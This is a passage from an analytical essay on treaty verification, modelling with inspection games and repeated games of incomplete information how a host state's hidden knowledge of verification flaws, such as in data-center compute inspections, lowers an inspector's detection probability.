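If the attacker can test both plans and prefers A when both would work, it uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the remaining 28% of cases both tests fail, and it abandons both plans. The same assumptions give the lives saved in each case:

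| What the attacker can test | Chance it uses A | Chance it uses B | Chance of no attack | Saved by protecting only B | Saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Only B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Some research makes no difference. If testing could only move B's chance to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B's chance would still be higher, so the attacker would choose B anyway.

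Brown and Cox conclude that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, and that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans. The chance of an attempt does fall from 1 to 0.72 in that case, but only because the attacker gives up attacks that would have failed. Every remaining attempt succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 0.72, the same as when the attacker can test only B and higher than the 0.6 when it can test neither.

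This improvement would worry an inspector. If success means escaping detection, a host that can test neither route cheats every time and gets caught in 40% of cases, while a host that can test both cheats in 72% of cases and never gets caught.

### Ezell's objection and the reply

Ezell and Collins (2011), in a *Letter to the Editor*, objected that the critics had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. They added that "simple toy examples" did not prove that the proposed methods would work on the scale of real terrorism risk. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, quote these objections and reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

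The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Analysts who know that the attacker can test B can work out the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 from their own information, without knowing the test's result. These are conditional probabilities of the kind that Ezell and colleagues defended, and Brown and Cox agree that such modeling is possible and recommend it. But analysts who don't know which tests the attacker can run can't tell which row of the table applies. Ezell and Collins had a point about scale, because a counterexample shows that one method can fail but not that another works better for thousands of targets.

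Past data may not help either. Brown and Cox invent a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, which makes A look more dangerous. The attackers know that some of them are elite and others ordinary. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers in 5% and 10%. B worked about twice as often for each group. It looked harder only because elite attackers made 1,000 of the 1,100 A attacks but just 11 of the 1,011 B attacks. An inspector who ranked routes by how often past cheating had gone undetected could make the same mistake if the most capable states had favored one route.

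The two sides also argued about expert forecasts. Ezell had cited a US military project for predicting crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which found that simple models nearly met these targets by relying on what had happened in the previous period. A model that used nothing else would miss every new conflict. Similarly, an inspector who always predicted that a compliant host would stay compliant could be just as accurate while missing every new violation.

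### From terrorist groups to treaty-bound states

Brown and Cox's central point applies at least as strongly to inspections, because a host can do its research by running tests in its own buildings, while terrorists usually have to scout a target from outside. A host may be more like an employee who steals nuclear material, since such an insider may understand a site's security system and its weaknesses. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), insiders stole the material or helped in every theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium whose method is known.

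The example's assumptions about the attacker's motives apply less well to a treaty-bound state. The attacker in the example loses nothing by failing, so after a disappointing test of B it might as well try A. A state can comply instead. If the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected, the state cheats only when its chance of escaping detection is above 0.5. Without a test, it would use B and get caught 40% of the time. With a test of B, it would cheat in the 60% of cases where B was safe and otherwise comply, because a 0.3 chance on A is too low. The test leaves the number of undetected violations unchanged, but the inspector no longer catches any violations.

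The C in the formula also matters less. A defender against terrorism has to compare the harm from an attack on a port with the harm from one on a power station, while a forbidden training run does roughly the same harm in a declared data center as in a hidden one. An inspector can therefore rank routes mainly by detection probability and cost.

A treaty inspector also faces one known government, so estimating what the other side knows is more realistic. Adversarial risk analysis is designed for this. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes how the analyst assigns probabilities to an opponent's aims, capabilities, beliefs and way of reasoning, then uses them to derive the probability of each action. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) cites Brown and Cox on the limits of conventional risk analysis and presents this method as a remedy. The National Academies expect it to suit situations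 with a few well-understood actors better than opportunistic terrorism.

In Brown and Cox's example, a defender using this method would estimate the chance that the attacker can test B. Assuming the attacker can otherwise test neither plan, splitting the protection saves 36,000 more lives if it can test B and 60,000 fewer if it can't, so splitting is better only if the chance is above 62.5%. This method uses explicit probabilities, as Ezell prefers, and accounts for the attacker's research, but the defender still has to estimate that chance.

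Neither approach has replaced the other. According to the National Academies, the Department of Homeland Security has continued to analyze nuclear terrorism with event trees, which trace an attack through successive steps and assign a probability to each. The Academies also warn that game theory is limited by how much analysts know about what adversaries "know, want, and have".

### A host that is partly informed

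Between a host that knows every weakness and one that knows none, there are many that have good but incomplete information. Suppose one of two routes has a detection probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, and the inspector doesn't know which is which. If a cheating host picks the weak route with probability a, the detection probability is

0.2a + 0.8(1 − a) = 0.8 − 0.6a.

A host that guesses has an a of 0.5 and faces the inspector's average detection probability. Each 10-percentage-point increase in a above that level lowers the detection probability by 6 points. The last two columns of the table show how this affects the inspector's conclusions. One uses the earlier assumption of a 20% chance that the host is cheating, and the other is based on the assumption that the host knows how reliable its information is.

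| Chance that the host picks the weak route (a) | Detection probability | Confidence in compliance if inspectors find nothing | Penalty needed to deter, compared with the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 89% | 1.0 times |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 86% | 1.9 times |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 84% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 0.20 | 83% | 4.0 times |

The inspector's confidence falls by only six points, because it depends mostly on the initial belief that the host was probably compliant. Deterrence is affected far more, because the penalty needed to deter cheating quadruples.

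The weakest-link rule from Baker and colleagues in effect sets a to 1. But an inspector who applied it to two averaged estimates of 0.5 would report 0.5, the figure for a host that knows nothing.

A host's a can also fall below 0.5 if its information is misleading. If a were 0.3, the detection probability would be 0.62. North Korea's decision to let inspectors wipe its glove boxes in 1992 suggests that such errors happen, but an inspector would be unwise to count on them.

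A single value of a also does not always describe a host well enough. An a of 0.75 could mean that the host's evidence is always 75% reliable, or that the host has an even chance of knowing the weak route for certain and otherwise guesses. If the host cheats regardless, the detection probability is 0.35 in both cases. But if the penalty is twice the gain, the host cheats only when its chance of being caught is below one third. The host with 75% reliable evidence then complies, because its chance of being caught is 0.35. The other host cheats in the half of cases where it knows the weak route and escapes 80% of the time, so 40% of all cases end in an undetected violation.

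Game theorists often model imperfect choice with a formula called quantal response, in which better options are more likely but not certain. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, use it for attackers facing decoys on computer networks. For the two routes here, where the chances of escape differ by 0.6, the formula becomes

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6λ)).

The parameter λ measures how reliably the adversary picks the better option. When λ = 0, the adversary chooses at random, and as λ grows, its choice approaches the best response. A value of a = 0.75 corresponds to a λ of about 1.8, and a = 0.9 to about 3.7.

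Unlike a fixed a, this formula makes the host more likely to find a large difference than a small one. If the inspector could even out the routes to 0.4 and 0.6, a host with a λ of 3.7 would pick the weaker one only about 68% of the time instead of 90%. The detection probability would rise from 0.26 to about 0.46, even though the two routes would still average 0.5. The formula was designed to model errors of judgment, though, and a host that makes none may still lack information.

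### Planning for the worst credible case

Brown and Cox propose robust optimization as a remedy, which doesn't require a single estimate of what the attacker knows. The defender lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with its information, including those that would follow from discoveries the attacker may have made. It then chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss across them.

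Across the three possibilities for testing plans A and B, protecting only B leads to 342,000 expected deaths in the worst case, when the attacker can test both. Splitting the protection leads to at most 144,000, so a robust planner splits it, although this adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can test neither plan. A planner that minimizes regret, the gap between its choice and the best choice in hindsight, would also split the protection, because its regret would be at most 60,000, compared with 198,000 for protecting only B.

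Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012), in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*, built a model of this kind for homeland security. Their defender knows only that the attacker's value for each target lies within some interval, and has no probabilities for the values inside it. The attacker's private information is therefore about its own preferences, whereas a host with a knowledge advantage has private information about the inspector's verification layers. The inspector could discover some of that information by testing its equipment more thoroughly. It could still use the method by putting intervals around detection probabilities instead of target values.

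The model includes a "budget of uncertainty", which limits how far the unknown quantities can together depart from their expected values. Suppose three stacked layers each have an estimated detection probability of 0.6 that could be as low as 0.3. The combined detection probability is 0.936 if all three estimates are right, 0.888 if one layer is at its worst, 0.804 if two are, and 0.657 if all three are. Planning for one bad layer therefore lowers the combined probability much less than planning for three. But if the layers could share a flaw, a budget of one bad layer would be too optimistic.

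*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) treats routes through a telecommunications network similarly, adding the worst credible margin to each one. The margin has to be credible because, if an inspector refuses to rule out that every layer on some route is useless, the worst-case detection probability is zero under every plan, and the method can't help the inspector choose between them.

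Worst-case planning can also waste money if the adversary doesn't behave as expected. In *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, Nikoofal and Gümüs compare attackers who choose targets in response to defenses with those who choose regardless of defenses. The defender should spread its budget to even out the expected damage from the first type, but concentrate it on a few likely targets against the second, and mistaking one type for the other leads to heavier losses. A host that hides forbidden work at a site because a powerful ministry runs the site would resemble the second type. Knowing the adversary's type becomes less valuable as the budget grows and eventually has no value, but inspectors seldom have budgets that large.

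Misjudging an adversary's values can also lead a government to misallocate its defenses. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found that a government may overspend on high-value targets if it greatly underestimates how much terrorists value the targets, and may leave low-value ones exposed if it greatly overestimates this.

Planning for an adversary that makes mistakes can work better than planning for a perfect one. In simulations with real software vulnerabilities, Rahman and colleagues found that defenses planned this way beat the standard method in all 144 scenarios where the defender had misjudged the attacker, with gains of 46% to 175% across their tests. Most of the advantage came from dropping the standard method's assumption that an attacker with several equally good options will take the one that suits the defender, so the result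 is weaker evidence against worst-case planning than it seems. Rahman and colleagues also note that robust methods can beat quantal response, which models people as error-prone, when the defender misjudges how error-prone they are.

*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) reviews other robust methods for games in which a defender commits to a strategy first. These methods protect against uncertain payoffs, ambiguity about the adversary's preferences, or an adversary whose choices are only roughly optimal. A plan that is robust in one of these ways may still be vulnerable to a flaw that only the host has found.

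An inspector can instead choose an acceptable result and look for the plan that tolerates the most error before falling short of it. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, argue that this is usually preferable to maximizing expected value when a government sets defense spending under extreme uncertainty. If an inspector with the two routes above requires a detection probability of at least 0.3, the system meets that requirement as long as *a* is no higher than 0.83. Judging whether the host is likely to be better informed than that may be easier than estimating *a* exactly.

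### Reporting an estimate with its assumption

A single detection probability for the two-route system omits the most important assumption, which is how well the host can tell the routes apart. An inspector could report that the probability is 0.5 if the host cannot tell them apart, 0.35 if it finds the weak one three times in four, and 0.2 if it always does. The inspector should also state whether the host's knowledge concerns the choice of route, hidden flaws or the timing of inspections, since a host may know a lot about one and little about another, and whether the figures apply to a host that cheats regardless or only when it finds a weakness.

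The inspector should also justify its choice of a with evidence, such as who made the chips, how long the host had custody of the sensors and whether the host could see their readings. An inspector with no such evidence should give the whole range from 0.2 to 0.5, because giving only the midpoint of 0.35 would imply knowledge of the host that the inspector doesn't have.

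## Inspection games in which only the host knows the flaw

In the two-route example above, the inspector watched both routes all the time, so only the host had a choice to make. Real inspectors have limited staff and money, so they must decide where and when to look, while a cheater decides where and when to cheat. An inspection game is a mathematical model of these two decisions. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the history of such models into three phases. From 1961 to about 1968, game theorists worked mainly on policing a ban on nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then turned their attention to nuclear material accounting and measurement errors. From 1985 on, more ambitious treaties and the failures in Iraq and North Korea led them to study how the political and technical sides of verification interact.

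### Why both sides randomize

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out the payoffs for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. With invented numbers, an undetected violation is worth 100 units to the host and costs the inspector 100. A detected violation costs the host 100 and the inspector 40, because the inspector would rather the host had complied. A check detects a violation with probability 0.8. It also raises a false alarm against a compliant host with probability 0.1, which costs each side 20. The average payoffs are then:

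| | Host complies | Host violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −2, host −2 | Inspector −52, host −60 |
| Inspector does not check | Inspector 0, host 0 | Inspector −100, host 100 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the inspector always checks, the host complies, and the inspector would do better to stop checking and avoid the false alarms. But then the host would violate, and the inspector would want to start checking again. The only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is for both to choose at random, each with odds that leave the other side indifferent. The host is indifferent if the inspector checks with a probability p such that

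−60p + 100(1 − p) = −2p,

which gives p ≈ 0.63. The inspector is indifferent if the host violates with a probability v such that

−52v − 2(1 − v) = −100v,

which gives v = 0.04.

Each side's odds depend on the other side's payoffs, so tripling the penalty would leave violations at 4% and cut checks from 63% to 31%. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, credit this observation to Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to criminal justice. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, describes a similar paradox, in which an inspector with better verification technology uses it less often. If a check in this example detected violations with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, the inspector would check only 53% of the time.

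### The advantage of announcing a strategy

The inspector can do better by announcing in advance how often it will check, if the host believes the announcement. Suppose the inspector commits to checking 64% of the time without saying when. The host now loses about 1.3 units to false alarms if it complies and 2.4 on average if it violates, so it complies. The inspector's expected loss falls from 4 units to 1.3, although it checks barely more often than before.

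In an inspector-leadership game, the inspector notifies the host of its procedures. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, model safeguards this way and find that under reasonable assumptions the host complies. The difficulty is making the inspector's commitment to those procedures credible. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, points out that once the host is complying, the inspector is tempted to stop raising alarms altogether. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections makes it harder to give in to that temptation.

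### Choosing the method least likely to be detected

So far the host has had only one way to violate. The standard survey of the field, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treats an inspection as a statistical test whose data the host can manipulate. As Kolokoltsov and colleagues explain, the survey solves the game in two steps. It starts with a host that has already decided to violate. The inspector accepts some false-alarm probability α and picks a test δ that produces it, while the host picks a violation method ω, or a random mix of methods. If β(δ, ω) is the chance that the method escapes the test, the outcome is

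β(α) = min over δ of [max over ω of β(δ, ω)].

The host chooses the method most likely to escape detection, and the inspector chooses the test that minimizes the host's best chance of escaping. The result is an input to the larger game, which determines how many false alarms the inspector should accept and how often the host violates.

Suppose one test misses 30% of violations by one method and 60% by another, while a second test misses 45% of both. The tests are equally good on average, but the inspector should use the second, because a host facing the first would always choose the method that escapes detection 60% of the time.

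Classical theory therefore accounts for the informed cheater. But the inspector can find the worst case only if it knows how well each test works against each method of cheating. If a hidden flaw let one method go undetected by the rival test 80% of the time, an inspector unaware of the flaw would still choose that test and expect it to miss cheating 45% of the time.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, solve a game in which detection probabilities differ between facilities and both sides know them. The inspector can visit one of the host's facilities during the year, and a thorough inspection of all of them at the end of the year reveals any violation. The inspector wants to shorten the time between a violation and its discovery, and the host wants to lengthen it. Both sides choose a facility with probability inversely proportional to its detection probability,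 so they favor those where detection is weakest. If two facilities have detection probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the inspector should visit the weaker one with probability 0.8, about 50 days into the year. Violations would then last 315 days on average.

The best strategy in this game depends only on technical figures such as detection probabilities. Avenhaus and Krieger consider this very important in practice, because estimates of a state's political gains and losses are rough. But a hidden flaw makes those technical figures wrong.

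### Weissenberger's uncertain partner

Weissenberger, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, noted that earlier models assumed both players knew each other's preferences and the detection probabilities. Weissenberger's 1991 paper drops the assumption about preferences. Its example is a treaty limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, such as the 150-kiloton limit then in force between the United States and the Soviet Union. The inspector measures each test and challenges the host if the reading is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms.

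The inspector doesn't know which of three types of host it faces. A violator cheats whatever the inspector does, a complier never cheats, and a deterrable host cheats unless the risk of being caught is high enough. If the inspector thinks a deterrable host is likely, it should set the threshold to deter one. Otherwise it should take the host's behavior as given and set the threshold according to how likely violations are.

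Sometimes it should not verify at all. Suppose there are no violators, and let accepted compliance be worth 1 to the inspector, an undetected violation 0 and a false alarm u. If verification correctly accepts compliance with probability y, false alarms cost the inspector (1 − u)(1 − y) on average. In return, verification stops a deterrable host from cheating, which is worth 1 whenever the host is of that type. If p is the chance that it is, verification is worthwhile only if

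p > (1 − u)(1 − y).

If false alarms occur 20% of the time and each one halves the value of compliance, p must be above 10%. This result fit the situation in 1991, when Americans were coming to believe that the Soviet Union would probably comply.

Both sides in the model still know how well the measurements work. Weissenberger shows that the inspector's expected payoff is highest just inside the region where the host is deterred and drops abruptly at the edge, so a small design mistake, which could come from misjudging the measurements, can cause a very large loss. Weissenberger therefore considers some caution natural. A margin that allows for ordinary measurement error might still be far too narrow for a flaw that only the host has found.

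### One check and two routes

A small game can show what happens when the inspector doesn't know its own detection probabilities. It uses the same two routes, where a check detects a violation with probability 0.2 on the flawed route and 0.8 on the sound one, but the inspector can now check only one route. Each route is equally likely to be the flawed one. The host commits a single violation on one route, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance. The inspector wants to maximize the probability of detection and the host wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. Each side knows whether the other has found out which route is flawed.

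If neither side knows about the flaw, the routes look identical and both sides choose at random. They pick the same route half the time, and a check there works with an average probability of 0.5, so the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If both know, the inspector checks the flawed route with a probability p that makes the two routes equally risky for the host:

0.2p = 0.8(1 − p).

This gives p = 0.8 and a detection probability of 0.16. The host also uses the flawed route 80% of the time, because always using it would be too predictable. Avenhaus and Krieger derive these odds for two facilities with the same detection probabilities.

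If only the host knows which of the two routes is flawed, the inspector can do no better than split its checks evenly between them. The host's risk of detection is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 on the flawed route and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on the sound one, so it always uses the flawed one. The inspector may guess that the host is doing this, but it still doesn't know which route to check.

If only the inspector knows which route is flawed, it always checks the sound one, since checking the flawed one is rarely worthwhile. The host doesn't know which is which and uses the sound route half the time, so the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

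| Who knows which route is flawed | Inspector checks the flawed route | Host uses the flawed route | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inspector | Never | 50% of the time | 0.40 |
| Neither | 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.25 |
| Both | 80% of the time | 80% of the time | 0.16 |
| Only the host | 50% of the time | Always | 0.10 |

An inspector who assumes that neither side knows about the flaw will estimate a detection probability of 0.25. If the host does know, that estimate is 2.5 times too high. The mistake doesn't make the inspector's checks any worse, because an even split is the best it can do in both cases, but nothing in its own procedures would reveal the error.

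When only the host knows of a flaw, telling the inspector about it raises the detection probability from 0.10 to 0.16. Revealing a flaw that neither side knew of to both of them lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.16, so whether publishing a flaw helps depends on who has already found it.

An inspector who knows about a flaw can also err by wrongly assuming that the host does not. The inspector would then always check the sound route and expect a detection probability of 0.40, but an informed host would always use the flawed route and never be caught. The 80–20 split guarantees a detection probability of 0.16 whatever the host knows. If k is the probability that the host knows about the flaw, always checking the sound route gives a detection probability of 0.4(1 − k), which exceeds 0.16 only if k is below 0.6.

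An inspector with private knowledge of the flaw can safely announce that it will check the sound route, as long as it doesn't say which route that is. If it must publish its odds of checking each route, any uneven split that depends on the flaw would help the host work out where the flaw is. Its best option is then to announce an even split, which brings the detection probability back to 0.25, the same as if it knew nothing. Checking the same route year after year would also reveal the flaw.

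### How the size of the flaw matters

The factor of 2.5 depends on how bad the flaw is. If a check detects with probability a on the flawed route and b on the sound one, the detection probabilities are

- b / 2 if only the inspector knows,
- (a + b) / 4 if neither knows,
- ab / (a + b) if both know,
- a / 2 if only the host knows.

The host's knowledge of the flaw therefore divides the detection probability by (a + b) / (2a), and the inspector's knowledge multiplies it by 2b / (a + b). Each factor is the same whether or not the other side knows. When a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the factors are 2.5 and 1.6. With a milder flaw, where a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, they fall to 1.25 and 1.2.

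If the flaw is so bad that a is zero, an informed host always escapes, even if the inspector also knows about the flaw. Moving checks around can't help, so the inspector has to repair the route or add another layer to it.

The factor also depends on the assumption that exactly one route is flawed. If each route independently has a 50% chance of a flaw, sometimes both are sound and the host has nothing to exploit. The detection probability is still 0.25 if neither side knows which routes are flawed, but 0.175 if only the host knows, so an estimate that assumes neither knows is about 1.4 times too high.

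### What other models keep from the inspector

Published models often give one side private information, but not necessarily about flaws. *Recursive Inspection Games*, by von Stengel (2014), concerns an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover. The host can count the visits, while the inspector discovers a violation only by visiting during the period when it occurs. After a period without a visit, only the host knows whether it cheated.

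The inspector loses nothing by not knowing how many violations the host plans or whether one has already gone unnoticed. Suppose there are three periods and one visit, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the reward for a successful one. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4, whether the host plans one violation or two. Planning two raises the host's expected gain from 0.5 to 0.75 of a single reward, but neither that plan nor a past unnoticed violation changes the inspector's best schedule. Not knowing something hurts the inspector only if knowing it would change what the inspector does. In the two-route game, an inspector who knew which route was flawed would check it 80% of the time instead of half the time.

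*A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) is about terrorism. In Blotto games, two opponents divide their resources among several sites. Here the defender moves first, and the attacker sees exactly how the defender has divided its resources before choosing a site to attack. Only the attacker knows how much it values each site. Neither of these advantages involves knowing that a defense works less well than the defender believes.

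| Model | What only the host or attacker knows | What both sides know about the checks or defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Weissenberger | Its own preferences | How often they catch violations and raise false alarms |
| von Stengel | Whether it has already cheated undetected | A visit during a violation always reveals it |
| Sequential Blotto game | How much it values each site | How the defender has divided its resources |
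| Two-route game, only the host informed | Which route is flawed | That one route is flawed, and how badly |

An inspector can't use the first three models to correct for hidden flaws, because they all assume that its beliefs about its own equipment are correct. Even the two-route game assumes that the inspector knows there is a flaw and how bad it is. An inspector unaware that either route was flawed would expect a detection probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 but achieve 0.10.

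### What a zero-sum game leaves out

The host in the two-route game always cheats, and the inspector cares only about catching it, so a detected violation is the inspector's best result. In the payoffs from Avenhaus, even a detected violation is a loss for the inspector.

False alarms also break the zero-sum form, since they hurt both sides. They make compliance less attractive, because a host that may be accused anyway has less reason to behave. If constant checking raises false alarms with probability α and each costs the host f, the condition that Avenhaus derives for compliance adds a term to the earlier threshold of G / (G + L):

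D > (G + fα) / (G + L).

When the penalty for a violation equals the gain from an undetected one, deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.5. If false alarms occur 20% of the time and each harms the host half as much as the penalty would, the required probability rises to 0.55. An inspector who suspects a flaw and makes its sensors more sensitive may therefore raise both the detection probability and the level needed for deterrence.

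Leaving false alarms aside, the host in the two-route game complies only if the penalty is large enough relative to the gain from cheating. The penalty must be at least 1.5 times the gain if only the inspector knows of the flaw, 3 times if neither side knows, 5.25 times if both know, and 9 times if only the host knows. An inspector who assumed that neither side knew might think a penalty of four times the gain was enough, but a host who knew of the flaw would cheat every time.

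Deterrence can leave the inspector more freedom than it has in the zero-sum game. If both sides know the flaw and the penalty is nine times the gain, the host complies as long as its chance of being caught is at least 0.10 on each route. The inspector can then check the flawed route anywhere from 50% to 87.5% of the time. Avenhaus and Krieger call such a set of strategies the "cone of deterrence", a term they credit to Kilgour. In many of the games they analyze, the best strategy against a host that is certain to cheat also lies inside the cone, so the inspector can use it without knowing whether the host is deterred.

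This convenience can disappear when only the host knows the flaw and the inspector announces its odds. If the penalty is six times the gain, the host cheats when its risk of being caught is below 1/7, or about 0.14. If the inspector splits its odds evenly between the two routes, the host's risk on the flawed route is 0.10, so it always cheats.

Now suppose the inspector announces that it will check A 75% of the time and B 25%. If A is the flawed route, the host's risk of detection is 0.15 on A and 0.20 on B, so it complies. If B is flawed, the risk on B is only 0.05, so the host cheats and escapes 95% of the time. Since the two cases are equally likely, the probability of an undetected violation falls from 90% to 47.5%. This improvement does not appear in the zero-sum game, because the host's average risk on the flawed route is 0.10 under both plans.

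With a penalty of ten times the gain, the ranking reverses. The host now cheats only if its risk of being caught is below about 0.09, so the even split deters it completely, while the uneven split fails to deter it whenever B is flawed. The inspector can't find out which route is flawed, but to choose between the two plans it needs to estimate what the host stands to gain and lose.

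## What the host gives away by using its knowledge repeatedly

A host that exploits a hidden flaw may show the inspector where the flaw is. This risk matters if the host wants to cheat every year, but not if it needs only one violation.

Game theorists first worked on this problem for arms control negotiators. In 1964 Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, began advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on its talks with the Soviet Union. In *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006), Aumann says that neither country knew how many weapons the other held, and that an American proposal in one round could give the Soviet side information to use in the next. He, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied such situations between 1965 and 1968, and MIT Press published their reports as a book in 1995.

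### Using a secret or hiding it

In the basic model, chance selects one of several games, and only one of the two players learns which. They then play that game repeatedly, and each sees the other's moves.

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a small example of the informed player's problem. The informed player chooses top or bottom, and the opponent chooses left or right. The game has two equally likely versions, and only the informed player knows which one they are playing. In one, it wins a point only at top left, and in the other, only at bottom right. If it always picks the row where it can win, it wins half the time in the first round, but the opponent then knows the version and avoids the losing column forever. If it ignores what it knows and picks rows at random, it wins a quarter of all rounds, and in a long game it can't do better.

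The host can also reveal part of its secret. In another of Renault's examples, with different payoffs, the informed player earns nothing in the long run by ignoring the secret or revealing all of it, but earns one point per round by giving a hint that is right three times in four.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all these cases. Let p be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to the first version of the game, and let u(p) be the value of the game if the informed player ignores its secret. An informed player who wants a high payoff can get a long-run average of exactly cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, cav u looks like a string pulled tight over the curve of u. Where cav u is above u, the informed player gains by revealing some information about its secret.

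A host wants a low detection probability, so for inspections the string goes under the curve. If V_T(p) is the average detection probability over T periods when both sides play as well as they can, then

V_T(p) → vex u(p) as T grows,

where vex u is the largest convex function that is nowhere above u.

### The two routes, played repeatedly

This example uses the two routes from the one-shot game, where a check detects a violation with probability 0.2 on the flawed route and 0.8 on the sound one. In every period, the host now commits a violation and the inspector checks one route. The flaw stays on the same route throughout. The inspector assigns probability p to route 1 being the flawed one.

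If the host ignores what it knows, a check on route 1 detects a violation there with an average probability of 0.8 − 0.6p, and a check on route 2 with 0.2 + 0.6p. These add up to 1, so the earlier formula ab / (a + b) leaves just their product:

u(p) = (0.8 − 0.6p)(0.2 + 0.6p) = 0.16 + 0.36p(1 − p).

The curve rises from 0.16 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0.16 at p = 1. The straight line joining its endpoints lies beneath the curve and is flat, so the long-run detection probability is 0.16 for every p. With even odds, the one-shot detection probability was 0.10.

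If the host uses the flawed route 80% of the time, as it would if the inspector knew about the flaw, its chance of detection is 0.16. If it ignored the flaw, the chance would be 0.25. If it always used the flawed route, the chance would be 0.10 at first but would rise to 0.20 once the inspector noticed and checked only that route.

Repetition therefore removes the host's gain from secrecy, but the flaw still does harm. An inspector who assumes that neither side knows which route is flawed will still expect 0.25, which is about 1.6 times too high, compared with 2.5 times for a single violation.

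The inspector can secure a detection probability of 0.16 in the long run without guessing the host's plans. In his review of the book, the mathematician Sylvain Sorin says that Aumann and Maschler designed the uninformed player's strategy to be immune to bluffing. In the two-route game, the inspector would keep two running averages of its detection probability, one assuming route 1 is flawed and the other assuming route 2 is. Whenever either average falls below 0.16, the inspector shifts its checks to raise that average. If the host only ever uses route 1, for example, the inspector can check route 1 every time. Its detection probability is then 0.2 if the route is flawed and 0.8 if it is sound, both above 0.16, so the inspector doesn't have to decide which is true.

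How long is the long run? With even odds, the average detection probability is 0.13 over two periods and 0.14 over three. In both cases the host's best plan is to use the flawed route in the first period and then play as if the inspector knew. Over ten periods the same plan would give 0.154. Renault proves a general limit on the informed player's advantage. In any period, its extra gain depends on how far its move shifts the opponent's belief, and the belief can shift only so much in total. For the two routes with even odds, this gives

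V_T ≥ 0.16 − 0.8 / √T.

The limit is very loose. It guarantees the inspector 0.15 only after 6,400 periods.

### When the inspector sees only what it catches

All of this assumes that the inspector sees which route the host used in every past period, but a real inspector has no record of the violations it misses.

Aumann and Maschler also solved a version in which each player receives only a signal after each period. Sorin points out that not using a secret then differs from not revealing it, and that not revealing it is what matters. The function u(p) now describes a host limited to strategies that give each signal the same probability whichever route is flawed. Renault confirms that the rest of the theorem holds unchanged.

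Suppose the inspector learns only whether its own check detected a violation. Let the host use route 1 with probability x if route 1 is flawed, and with probability y if route 2 is. The signals give nothing away if a check on either route succeeds equally often in both cases:

0.2x = 0.8y and 0.8(1 − x) = 0.2(1 − y).

The only solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, which means that the host uses the flawed route 80% of the time, whichever route that is. A check then has a 0.16 chance of success on either route. Because the chances are equal, the inspector could catch the host a thousand times and still not know which route was flawed.

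Aumann summed up the theory for Hart by saying that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". In this version, the host uses its knowledge without revealing it, because the inspector sees less than the basic model assumes. But the host gains nothing by keeping the flaw secret, since an inspector who knew about it would do no better than 0.16.

An inspector who learned nothing after each period, perhaps because a laboratory took years to analyze its samples, would be worse off. The host could use the flawed route every time and face a detection probability of 0.10 for as long as the delay lasted.

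| What the inspector learns after each period | Long-run detection probability | Does the inspector find out which route is flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which route the host used | 0.16 | Yes |
| Whether its own check detected a violation | 0.16 | Not if the host plays well |
| Nothing | 0.10 | No |

Seeing only signals of the host's moves, rather than the moves themselves, can also slow the inspector down. When both sides see each other's moves, the host's advantage shrinks in the worst case in proportion to 1 / √T, where T is the number of periods, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many periods. With signals, Renault gives a worst case of roughly 1 / ∛T, so the same cut takes about 1,000 times as many.

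### When one detection ends the game

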